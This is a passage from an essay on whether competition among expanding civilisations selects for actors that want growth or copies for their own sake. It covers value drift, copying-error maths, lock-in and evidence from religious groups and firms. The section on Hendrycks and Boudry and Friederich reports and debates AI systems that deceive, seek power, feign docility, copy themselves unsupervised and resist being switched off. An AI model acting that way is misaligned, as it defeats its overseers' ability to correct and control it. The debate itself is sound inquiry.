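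Bob stops buying because he can't read any faster. If he reads 50 books a year for 60 years, he has no use for a 3,001st, and with a good library nearby he may not need to own any. B has no such limit during the race, because another star always means more happy lives. It is like a reader with unlimited time, who would keep buying books for as long as Alice does. The example therefore counts against Christiano only for actors whose goals are easy to satisfy, or once acquiring more gets in the way of using what they have.

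B differs from the collector once it begins to use its stars. Happy towns use energy that B could otherwise put into ships or weapons. If B uses 1% of its remaining store every thousand years, half of it will be gone after about 69,000 years, while the collector will have lost only what decays naturally. A's copies need energy too, so at this stage wanting reproduction as an end gives A no advantage over B, and both end up with less energy than an actor who wants only to keep things.

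The difference may take a very long time to appear. A given amount of energy can support more computation as the universe gets colder, so Shulman mentions that some actors might want to use a star system's energy slowly, over trillions of years. If A and B both live on computers, each might get more of what it wants by waiting. An observer would then see A, B and the collector guarding their stars in much the same way, long after the race was over. The only thing that might make A and B use their resources sooner is fear of invasion, since nobody can steal energy that they have already turned into copies or happy lives.

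Some actors would stop before the frontier closed because growth had begun to destroy what it was meant to serve. Suppose a people settle new worlds so that their language and customs will last. At first, more worlds make the customs safer. But to keep up with rivals, they eventually have to replace their children with faster minds that have no language or customs. They could then own a thousand galaxies where nobody remembered why their ancestors had expanded. If they noticed this in time, they would slow down and accept a smaller territory, while an actor that wanted territory for its own sake would have no reason to stop.

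B is less exposed to this danger because it doesn't mind who does the work or whose lives are happy in the end. Its ships can carry unconscious machines, as long as the machines create conscious people later. How much an actor loses by competing depends partly on how much of what it values has to survive the journey, and B can wait until the end to create nearly everything it values.

### Giving up territory for something better

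A trade can also distinguish those who want territory from those who want to use it. Suppose that A and B each hold 100 systems when the race ends. B wants happy people to fill as many systems as possible. A's copies are neither happy nor unhappy, and A doesn't care whether they are happy. A offers to make all its copies happy if B hands over 20 systems. B should accept, because happy people would then fill 200 systems instead of 100. Even if happy copies each need 10% more resources, A would have room for about 9% more copies than before. The collector would turn down any such offer that left it with fewer systems.

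Both sides gain from this bargain, but it leaves A with three-fifths of the territory. Those who value reproduction as an end would have gained power here without selection favoring them. A future observer who counted systems might conclude that A had beaten B, when B had traded some of its share for something it wanted more.

Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for something that satisfies two different views at once, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If A wants copies of itself and B wants bliss, happy copies of A would be another. But Forethought doubts that such bargains will help much when each actor wants as much as possible of something very specific. If B wants only one extraordinary kind of bliss, and A's copies couldn't feel it and still be copies of A, no hybrid good would satisfy both. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two faiths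 that each want the galaxies filled with worshippers of their own god have less to offer each other than either could offer someone who mainly wants to protect the environment.

Trade is easiest with people who don't need much, like the community that wanted one beautiful planet. In one of Forethought's examples, a group content with an ordinary utopia takes the Milky Way, and a group that wants to maximize total welfare takes every other reachable galaxy. Each gets nearly everything it wanted.

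B can make these trades because it cares what happens on other people's worlds, but others can use that concern to threaten it. In Forethought's example, a man cares a great deal about animals and a woman doesn't, so she can demand his resources by threatening to mistreat them. In the same way, someone could threaten to fill a system with miserable people unless B gave up ten of its own systems. This threat wouldn't work on the collector, which would lose no territory if it were carried out. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who do, even if nobody ever carries one out. B could announce that it will never give in, but a neighbour who didn't believe this might create the miserable people to test it.

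## Whether values survive copying and whether competition lasts

The Eudaimonians' plan depends on an instruction to create good lives, which their probes must carry from star to star and copy at every stop. If copying errors are frequent enough, the probes that reach the most distant galaxies may no longer have the instruction. Writers on the long-term future call this value drift, an unintended change in values over time or from one generation or copy to the next. Selection requires heritable differences, unequal success and time, so its effect on the far future depends on how well values survive copying and how long competition lasts.

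### Children, staff and software

Humans have never had a reliable way to pass on their values. Christiano (2013), in *Why Might the Future Be Good?*, describes children as "very lossy copies" of their parents. Even a mother who wants her children to think for themselves would like them to keep valuing independent thought, but she can't ensure that they will. He likewise expects new staff to slowly shift a foundation's values back towards those of the population it hires from.

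Suppose a founder starts a foundation with 100 employees who all share her aims. Each year ten of them leave at random, and the foundation replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in five shares her aims. After n years, the expected number of employees who share her aims is 20 + 80 × 0.9^n, which is about 30 after 20 years. In the long run, the mix of values among employees approaches the mix among applicants, regardless of what the founder wanted.

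Poor copying also weakens selection, which Christiano says can act only on traits that pass reliably to the next generation. If a family gets rich by planning centuries ahead, but the grandchildren are no more far-sighted than their neighbours, the family's advantage soon disappears. He suggests that control over the next generation's values may be the most fundamental change that machine intelligence brings, because selection could then act on those values directly. So accurate copying preserves group B's wish for happy lives, but also lets any advantage group A gets from wanting copies build up over thousands of generations.

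Software should be much easier to copy accurately than people. Assadi expects that an advanced artificial system could store a very detailed record of its values, correct errors in the record, and respond intelligently to anything that threatened the computers holding it. The system need not age or die, and if its goals drifted, someone might reset it to an earlier state. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt the controls of a self-copying machine, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy it instead of giving it new aims.

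Carrying several copies of an instruction would also help a great deal. Suppose a probe carries nine copies of the Eudaimonians' instruction, each with a one in 1,000 chance of corruption on the voyage, and follows whatever most of them say. For the instruction to be lost, at least five copies would have to be corrupted, and the chance of that is about one in eight trillion if they fail independently. Living cells do something similar. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, reports that DNA copying starts with about one error in 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair reduce this to one in ten billion or fewer in cells like ours.

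If each copy has probability u of losing the original aim, a line of copies keeps it for n generations with probability (1 − u)^n. After 1,000 generations, about 63% of lines have lost the aim if u is one in 1,000, but only about one line in a billion has if u is one in a trillion.

### When the altered copies grow faster

These figures assume that altered copies multiply no faster than faithful ones. Suppose instead that losing the aim lets a copy grow faster by a fraction s in each round, perhaps because it no longer sets anything aside for happy towns. The ratio of altered copies to faithful ones after n rounds is then

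R = u/(u + s) × [((1 + s)/(1 − u))^n − 1].

With a growth advantage of 1%, the results are very different:

| Chance of losing the aim at each copying | Altered after 1,000 copyings, no advantage | Altered after 1,000 copyings, 1% advantage | Copyings until half are altered, 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.98% | 227 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a million | 2,314 |

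Large gains in copying accuracy delay the change only modestly. If engineers made the more accurate system another million times more accurate, the altered copies would catch up after about 3,700 rounds of copying instead of 2,314. Once altered copies exist, they multiply on their own, so the rate of new errors matters less and less.

The race for empty stars may involve only about 80 doublings, far fewer than 2,314 copyings. At an error rate of one in a trillion, only about one probe in eight billion would have lost its instruction by the end, even with the 1% advantage. The Eudaimonians' instruction should therefore survive the journey if their engineers are competent. But software that copies itself once a week would reach 2,314 copyings in about 44 years.

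The calculation probably exaggerates the danger from random errors. Most errors would break a copy or make no difference, and very few would remove an aim while leaving everything needed for faster growth intact. A group that made only a billion copies at this error rate would probably never produce an altered one. The formula also holds whatever the altered copies want, even if they have lost only the habit that slowed their ancestors down.

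Even an accurate copy can change later by learning. Bostrom thinks that preventing such drift completely might require a static society that banned experiments and reorganisation, and he would not want to live in one.

He suggests a less drastic remedy, which he calls a safety pact. Before an upload makes an important change to her mind, she copies herself and lets the copy undo the change if it thinks the result is worse. This should catch obvious disasters. It would be harder to apply to a slow change in which every step looked like an improvement, because the copy that approved the tenth step might be one the original would already have rejected. The upload could always make the oldest copy the judge, but then she could never learn anything that copy couldn't appreciate.

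### What it takes to stay the same

In a comment on Christiano's post, the reader who doubted that actors with stable values could compete against messier designs added that such an actor might survive if it had no rivals, even if it was too inefficient to survive among them. He also said that many AI researchers preferred "heuristic soup", his term for designs that combine many rules of thumb instead of reasoning from a fixed goal. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and said his argument hadn't dealt with this.

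Checking copies for errors preserves more copies with the original aim whenever it slows growth by less than the proportion of copies it saves. Suppose that checking prevents all errors but reduces the number of copies made in each round by a fraction c, and that without checking a fraction u lose the original aim. Compared with a group that does no checking and makes no errors, the number of copies with the original aim is multiplied each round by 1 − c with checking and by 1 − u without it. If c and u are both one in 1,000, that number is about 37% as large after 1,000 rounds either way. Checking may be worthwhile even if it slows growth by more than u, because unchecked copies with new aims can become rivals.

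Keeping nine copies of a short instruction would easily pass this test, but refusing improvements might not. Suppose an actor rejects every new way of thinking it can't prove harmless, and so multiplies its size by 1% less each round than a rival that accepts them all. If they start at the same size, the actor will be about 23,000 times smaller than the rival after 1,000 rounds. The objection to Christiano is therefore much more serious if an actor has to stop learning to keep its values stable than if it only has to check its files.

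### Whether selection will shape artificial systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on advanced AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He expects AI development to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there will be many different systems, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy some of their features. Hendrycks also expects companies and governments, in trying to beat their rivals, to hand over more and more decisions to the most effective systems. He thinks these systems will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. All this might happen very quickly, because AI generations could be very short.

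Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ widely in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people killed the dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

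They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. One is whether traits pass only from parents to offspring. AI developers borrow ideas from one another all the time, so a successful feature can spread without the system that first had it. Another is whether change comes in small steps. Engineers can replace a whole design at once. The most important is whether intelligent agents guide the process.

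By this standard, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. The AI systems that Boudry and Friederich discuss were fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed weapons.

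One objection is that a selfish system might understand how its designers select systems and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich accept this possibility but reply that it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

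Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures, exposed after a bomb destroyed one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988, led to expensive settlements and helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because people use it for so many purposes and engineers understand its workings so poorly. They answer that breeders improved crops and animals for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. Those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, though, and an AI, unlike a potato, might resist being removed.

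They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection over many generations would produce systems that tried to dominate others and resisted being switched off. Even then, they suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to selection.

Even if this last suggestion holds for one system, it may not hold for many. Each of a thousand AI systems could plan its own development carefully and still lose ground to others that planned for faster growth, and the result would be a population that nobody had planned. Bostrom similarly argues that a state that controls evolution within its borders will still face selection among states.

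Breeders face the same problem. A company that breeds modest, obedient systems may do well as long as customers and regulators want them. If customers and regulators come to want results above everything else, companies that breed more ruthless systems will replace it, even though each company still controls its own products. Forethought likewise expects most future beings to be artificial, with whatever preferences their designers choose. So domestication puts the designers' values in control for as long as there are designers, but the longer-term outcome depends on whether the designers have to compete.

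Even if Hendrycks is right about selfish systems, that only partly supports Hanson's prediction that people will want descendants as an end. A system that deceives its owners, gathers money and avoids being switched off might do so to win a contract. Boudry and Friederich note that we can describe cocker spaniels as if their genes were using floppy ears to get humans to breed more spaniels. Spaniels have spread very successfully, but they don't seem to want there to be more spaniels.

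### Three things that could stop the competition

All the results above depend on competition continuing. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. He finds it hard to see how we could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

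Anyone who agrees can calculate a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each condition is missing. If you think there is a 70% chance that no world government will exist, a 60% chance that coordination will then be weak, and a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both of the others are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%, provided humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. Assadi argues that ruling out such a future would require confidence about several uncertain things, though he doesn't argue for any particular numbers. To get below 1% with three equal figures, for example, you would have to put each at about one in five.

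The result is a lower bound because none of the three would be certain to work. A world government might choose to leave competition alone, or it might collapse. But we can't tell from the multiplication who would win the competition. If Christiano is right, A and B might compete for a million years without either gaining on the other or changing its mind.

#### Coordination among rivals

Assadi's best example of coordination without a government comes from Alanya, a town in Turkey where fishers were at risk of overfishing. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day. This gave everyone a turn at the good spots, and the fishers could see for themselves if someone was in the wrong one.

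Rivals who want such an agreement may still fail to reach it because neither knows how strong the other is, or because neither can credibly promise to keep it. Suppose two states agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that state 60% of the disputed territory, but the extra territory might make it strong enough to take the rest. Assadi discusses possible solutions, such as leaving large sums with a third party or jointly building machines to enforce the treaty.

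Joint machines are only as trustworthy as the people who build them. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed from the measurements, so that an object containing very little nuclear material could pass for a real warhead. With such software, a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi concludes that we have no good reason to be sure that future technology will favour honesty over deception, even among AI systems that can show one another their code.

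Distance would make agreements harder to enforce. The fishers of Alanya could catch a cheat the same morning, but a group 500 light years away could break an agreement for 500 years before its neighbours saw anything, and they would need at least 500 more to respond. Agreements about space may therefore have to rely on machines that the parties send with the first ships, before anyone has a chance to cheat.

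#### Safety behind a barrier

If defence were much easier than attack, people would not need to reach an agreement, because they could ignore their competitors without losing what they have. Assadi mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who escaped the spread of farming because for thousands of years nobody had ships that could bring many people there. A group that hates competition could follow the Eudaimonians' plan and compete hard only until it was similarly safe.

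A defensive advantage protects whoever is there when it begins, including group A if it already owns most of the galaxy. It also doesn't prevent changes from within. A faction that has more children than the others may still fill a territory that no invader can reach.

### One decision-maker

Bostrom doubts that anything less than a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is any world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligence without rivals. Suppose one country taxes the Mindless Outsourcers of his earlier scenario and uses the money to support people who still enjoy music and friendship. A neighboring country that doesn't do this will grow faster, and eventually the first country will have to abandon its policy or lose its influence. A singleton could keep the policy because it has no rivals.

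A singleton would not have to abolish everything it disliked. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because outsourcing would still be the best way to do many jobs, and beings without inner lives could be as useful to us as other species are. But the singleton would have to make sure that enough resources stayed with beings whose lives were worth living, and prevent any internal group from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution.

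It is uncertain how such a power might arise. Assadi considers gradual agreement among national elites, a new religion or ideology, and conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world economic output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump today might take a country from 15% to 95%. But if several countries made the jump at about the same time, perhaps none could conquer the others. He also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one lasting a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left.

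According to Assadi, Hanson worries that a world government would decay. Living things age, and legal systems, software and firms seem to deteriorate too. When a firm deteriorates, a younger one can take its customers, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. If it decayed until it broke apart, competition would resume among the pieces.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears almost the opposite. A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that permits only safe changes. Both could be right, since a government can become very bad at everything else and still be good at staying in power.

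Accurate copying would fix only some kinds of government decay. If officials gradually forget or distort the founders' aims, the government could check their understanding against the original. But if the rules no longer suit a changed world, copying them perfectly doesn't help. A ruler who wanted the rules to adapt would have to let someone change them, and those changes could again drift from the founders' aims.

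### The case for an early end

Forethought thinks that power and values could become very hard to dislodge within our lifetimes. Its essay compares history's constant change to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles. So far, rulers have failed to entrench their power and values because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or new technology upset their plans. Advanced AI might remove the first two obstacles, and the third would disappear once people had discovered nearly everything they could.

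The essay describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. The power would train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then give that AI control over the police and the army, or build military robots that obey the constitution themselves. It would store copies of the AI in many places and reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same goals as they learned and changed. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the American constitution.

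Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, so early lock-in doesn't require one of them to conquer the other. It doesn't require oppression either, since a dictator who could design his subjects could make them support him sincerely and wouldn't need to watch them. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give every new being the moral views of the day. Forethought worries that this could end moral progress, if progress happens partly because old people die and young people see things differently. People might also make their own views permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt.

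Forethought includes values that specify how they should be revised among those that could become fixed. Group C could therefore try to lock in a fair procedure and leave its results open, rather than lock in a particular picture of the ideal future. Group A could lock in a demand for copies. In each case the outcome would depend on who was powerful at the time, and selection would have influenced it mainly by helping to determine who that was.

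In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which short periods of entrenchment lead to longer ones. Leaders who are sure of keeping power for ten years might use them to develop technology that would keep them in power for a hundred. Entrenchment could therefore last indefinitely even if no method available at the start would last forever.

Forethought isn't confident that any of this will happen. It estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate leaves a great deal undecided, and it is a judgement rather than a calculation from data.

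Early lock-in would also leave less time for selection than late lock-in, but even a few years might be enough. In the earlier example, the fast-growing 1% of the population needed 466 generations to become half of it, which is only about nine years for software with a generation of one week. If uploads or AI systems copied themselves freely for a decade before anyone established a lasting order, the values that became fixed could already be those of the fastest growers. Whether lock-in comes before or after mass copying therefore matters more than its date. A constitution that came into force before mass copying began would preserve something like present human values, with all their variety, but one that came into force a few years after it began might not.

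### Meeting other civilisations

Even a perfectly stable government of everything that began on Earth might one day meet aliens. According to Assadi, the researcher Lukas Finnveden has pointed out that the problem of stopping competition will recur whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Such meetings may be plausible, since Forethought guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

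Civilisations that stay on one planet or die young don't have distant borders, so any neighbours we met far from home would be among those that had spread and lasted. But they could have spread to make more copies of themselves, to create happy lives or to keep a promise, and a single government could have done so at its own pace without ever facing a competitor.

Differences in speed would also matter less between civilisations than within one. Suppose two equally common kinds of civilisation expand at 99% and 90% of the speed of light. If they start at the same time and grow without meeting anyone, each faster civilisation will cover about a third more space, giving the faster kind 57% of the space covered by both. Selection would need many more rounds to raise that share to nearly 100%, but whole civilisations rarely have offspring that start again from a single planet. In a finite reachable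 universe, each civilisation may meet only a few others.

Contact with another civilisation could matter more through war or the fear of it. A government that knew of no enemies might lock in a ban on warships and then be unable to repeal it in time. One that foresaw this could keep a large fleet for billions of years as a precaution, but it would have to stop the fleet's commanders from taking over. The fleet could therefore bring back the selection within the civilisation that the government had been set up to end.

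Peaceful neighbours could instead agree by treaty to a permanent border. Each would then keep the values it had when they met, if it could prevent its own values from drifting. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. After that, a civilisation would face rivals only within its own group.

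## What families, religions and organisations show

For clues about what rival groups competing for star systems might want, we can look at groups on Earth that have outgrown their neighbours for decades and ask what their members wanted. One example is the Amish, North American Christians who avoid much modern technology and travel by horse and buggy. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), they numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Their families have five or more children on average, at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders convert.

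At that rate the Amish double every 22 years and would number more than 200 million in two centuries. They grew by only about 2.5% in the latest year, but the figures are estimates and a single year is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews in Israel are a larger example. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million of them, or 12.9% of the country's population. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, compared with 2.3 for other Jewish women in Israel. Births and deaths alone would make the Haredi population grow by 3.85% a year, but more people leave than join, so it grows by 3.45%. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give higher figures of 1.45 million people, 6.5 births per woman and 4.2% annual growth.

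The two teams disagree partly because it isn't obvious who counts as Haredi. Regev and Miletzky use an algorithm that infers this from details such as where people live and which schools they attended. Small differences in growth change forecasts a lot. An official projection put Haredim at 32% of Israel's population by 2065, whereas Regev and Miletzky expect about 23% if Haredi women keep averaging 6.2 children, and 18% if the average falls to five.

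About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, and the share may be rising. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* reports that 12.5% of people born between 1997 and 2001 and raised Haredi have left, compared with 8.9% of those born between 1982 and 1986. But two-thirds of those who leave still call themselves religious or traditional-religious. Whether their leaving counts as losing a descendant depends on whether their parents wanted grandchildren of any kind, Jewish grandchildren or Haredi ones.

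Haredi Jews and the Amish copy their values far less accurately than software could. If each generation of a family line has a 13.5% chance of leaving, the line has less than a one-in-four chance of still being Haredi after ten generations. The groups grow anyway because they have so many children. On average, a Haredi woman has about three daughters, of whom 2.6 stay, and an Amish woman has about 2.4, of whom 2.1 stay.

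### Why parents have large families

Regev and Miletzky trace the Haredi wish for large families to the biblical commandment to be fruitful and multiply, and to a belief that the extended family is the foundation of communal life. An Orthodox writer for Religion News Service calls religious law the main motive. Duty drives this growth, as it did in the imaginary church whose members had to raise four children.

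The Jewish duty to have children is more open-ended than the church's. A couple can satisfy the biblical commandment with a small family. But Jew in the City's *Why Do Orthodox Jews Have So Many Kids* (2019) explains that the medieval philosopher Maimonides taught that people who have done so still have a rabbinic duty to keep having children.

Duty is probably not the only reason religious couples have large families. On its *Large Families* page, the Hasidic movement Chabad describes having children as a partnership with God and says that many religious couples are glad to raise as many as they are blessed with. A couple who feel this way may want each child for its own sake. But wanting children isn't the same as wanting as many descendants as possible. A couple who wanted that would care as much about the size of their grandchildren's families as about the size of their own.

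Large families can also be a means to political power. An essay in Sapir (2024) argues that the commandment matters less than political organisation, because Haredi parties have used their leverage in coalition governments to win financial support for their communities. According to Cahaner and Malach, the two main Haredi parties raised their share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. A party leader could value large families for the votes they eventually bring, even if the mothers had their children out of duty.

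A group can gain power in a democracy through numbers while owning much less than its share of the country's wealth. Haredi households, for example, earn about 60% as much as other Jewish households, and a third of Haredi families are poor. Numbers might help such a group far less in a race for empty stars, where there may be no elections.

The commandment alone can't explain how many children Haredi women have, because the number changed while the commandment stayed the same. Regev and Miletzky find that Haredi women had 4.8 children on average in 1955, 7.3 in 2003 and 6.2 in 2023. In the Lithuanian stream, which emphasises Torah study, the average rose from 3.7 to 7.4 in 45 years, far too fast for genetic selection to be the main cause. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to the spread of an ideal of lifelong religious study for men, which went together with a higher value on large families.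 They suggest that the later fall may be due to expensive housing, women's more demanding jobs and cuts in child allowances.

Even asking parents directly might not settle what they want. In *How Haredi Women Embody Reproductive Authority*, an article from the Jewish Orthodox Feminist Alliance, many Haredi women in Jerusalem told the interviewer that they didn't discuss their reproductive decisions with their husbands, relatives or friends. A community's public reasons for having children may therefore leave out much of what its members consider in private.

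We know more about why the Amish spread to new places. They founded 43 new settlements in North America in the past year. Elizabethtown College lists reasons for moving such as cheap farmland, suitable work, rural isolation, living near relatives and resolving quarrels within the church. They take new land to preserve a way of life, like the people in the earlier example who settled new worlds to protect their customs. This fits Christiano's view that a group can expand successfully without valuing expansion for its own sake, though the Amish would need less farmland if they had fewer children.

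### Groups that have no children

The Shakers, a Christian sect that became established in America in the late eighteenth century, required all members to be celibate. They grew by winning converts and taking in orphans, many of whom left when they grew up. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now, though other people still copy their furniture.

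A group that rejects reproduction can still survive. Catholic monks and nuns are celibate, and some of their orders have lasted for well over a thousand years. They belong to a church whose other members have children and bring them up to admire monks. Hanson could say that the church reproduces as a unit and the monks help it to do so, as worker bees help a hive. The Shakers, who were also celibate, had no such wider population, so they depended on persuading strangers.

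### Whether selection will raise birth rates

If people from large families tend to have large families, they should make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add this effect to the United Nations' population forecasts. The UN assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page assume instead that the birth rate moves towards the average size of the families that children come from.

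These families are larger than the average family. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three. The average couple has two children, but three-quarters of the children come from families of three, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5. In Collins and Page's model, the average number of children per woman, f, changes in each generation by

Δf = h²(θ − f),

where θ is the average family size from the children's point of view and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genetic differences.

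Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of the range that most studies of modern populations find, and assume a generation of 30 years. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. In this distribution θ is one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or one child per century, in every country where it has finished falling.

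With heritability included, the forecast world average at the end of this century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and the population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Collins and Page don't extend the forecast further. If they did, the equation would give the absurd result that women would be having ten more children each after another thousand years.

There is good evidence that fertility runs in families. In one Danish sample that Collins and Page cite, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of the cohort born in 1968–69 but had 15.1% of that cohort's children by the end of 1994. Before birth rates fell in modern times, genetic differences seem to have explained little of the variation in how many children people had. Contraception and other changes may have made genetic differences matter more, because people who don't want children can now avoid having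 them.

Collins and Page don't claim to know which inherited traits lead to larger families. They mention the desire for children, personality, the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility. Some studies find that desires and expectations about family size are heritable, so selection could make people want children more, which may be the start of what Hanson expects. But selection could also favour traits other than wanting children, such as often forgetting to take contraceptive pills.

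Collins and Page also assume that nothing new will lower fertility. They discuss a model by the demographer Martin Kolk and colleagues in which a way of life with few children spreads through a population, and birth rates then recover as people who prefer larger families become more common. But if attractive new ways of life keep appearing, birth rates can stay low. Someone whose ancestors kept having children after the invention of contraception might still prefer a future form of entertainment to parenthood.

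Hanson doubts that we can count on a recovery. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he contrasts Collins and Page's work with papers that warn of birth rates falling far below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. He also notes that no such selection effect appeared when the populations of ancient Greece and Rome declined.

There is a more basic problem, which is that passing on high fertility from parents to children doesn't guarantee growth. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have R daughters each, that a proportion p of these daughters go on to have large families, and that nobody joins from outside. The group grows only if

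R × p > 1.

If R is 1.4 and p is 0.6, each generation of the high-fertility group is 16% smaller than the last. If everyone else also has too few children to replace themselves, the whole population shrinks. A researcher studying this population would still find that women from large families had more children than other women, and might wrongly conclude that these families would eventually make the population grow. Recruits from low-fertility families can offset the group's losses, but there may be too few of them.

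R can also fall over time. A group may have more children than any other and still have too few to replace itself. The Amish and the Haredim pass the test easily at present, with values of about 2.1 and 2.6. If Haredim kept leaving at the current rate, their births would have to fall to about 2.4 per woman before the group stopped growing. That would take about 60 years at the average pace of decline between 2003 and 2020, but Haredi fertility has been steady since 2020. We can't tell from twenty years of data whether the decline has ended or only paused.

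Heritability isn't fixed either. Vogl argues that the link between parents' and children's fertility weakens when a country's birth rate starts to fall and strengthens later. This would first speed up the decline and then slow it down. The heritability of 0.3 in recent studies may therefore not hold even over the next century.

These disputes concern people, whose children often reject their way of life. In a group of accurate copies, almost all successors would keep the group's way of life, so the group would grow as long as each member produced more than one successor. We can infer little from the human evidence about what such a group would want.

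### Converts, conquerors and employees

Groups can grow just as fast without high birth rates. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that the number of Christians grew by about 40% a decade, from 1,000 in the year 40 to nearly 34 million in 350. This is about 3.4% a year, almost the same as Regev and Miletzky's figure for the Haredim today. Stark assumed the starting number and chose a growth rate that gave plausible later totals, so his estimate shows only that such growth was possible.

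He thought that births contributed, but much of this growth must have come from conversion. Missionaries may have wanted to save other people's souls, felt a duty to spread their faith, or both. Neither motive requires wanting a large church for its own sake. Conversion also slows as a group runs out of people to convert.

Conquest can be even further from an organisation's stated aims. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade. Britain's Parliament declared in 1784 that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, and the Company's directors often complained that wars were using up its profits. But its officers in India could gain promotion, plunder or security by conquering neighbouring states. By the 1850s the Company controlled most of the subcontinent, directly or through local rulers. The British Crown took over from it in 1858.

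Nobody in this story needs to have valued territory for its own sake. An organisation can expand because its rules reward people who expand it, which fits Alchian's point that success needn't reflect intentions. A far-future power-holder could gain territory because commanders many light years away took it against their leaders' orders.

These cases bear on Christiano's claim that organisations which value expansion for its own sake have found it easier to expand than those which want it as a means. He presented this as a casual impression and gave no data. The claim is hard to test because people tend to see that an organisation has grown and infer that it values growth for its own sake. A fair test would need evidence of the organisation's values that doesn't depend on its growth.

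The closest evidence on whether leaders value expansion for its own sake comes from research on company managers. In the 1950s the economist William Baumol proposed that managers of large firms often try to increase sales, as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Later studies in the United States found that a firm 10% larger than another typically paid its chief executive about 3% more. If that held as a firm grew, doubling its size would raise the chief executive's pay by about 23%, so he might pursue growth even if it made shareholders poorer. Growth would still be a means to higher pay, though an outsider might think the firm was pursuing growth for its own sake.

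The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that firms waste money on growth when they have more cash than good uses for it. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies spent heavily on exploration that earned poor returns, and bought businesses they knew little about. Takeovers forced some of them to cut back. This supports Christiano in part, because managers who pursued size did make their firms bigger for a while. But it also suggests that an organisation can grow too much for its own good, as the Locusts did when they burned two star systems to gain one. Shareholders could stop the oil companies by selling them, but an independent civilisation might have nobody to stop it.

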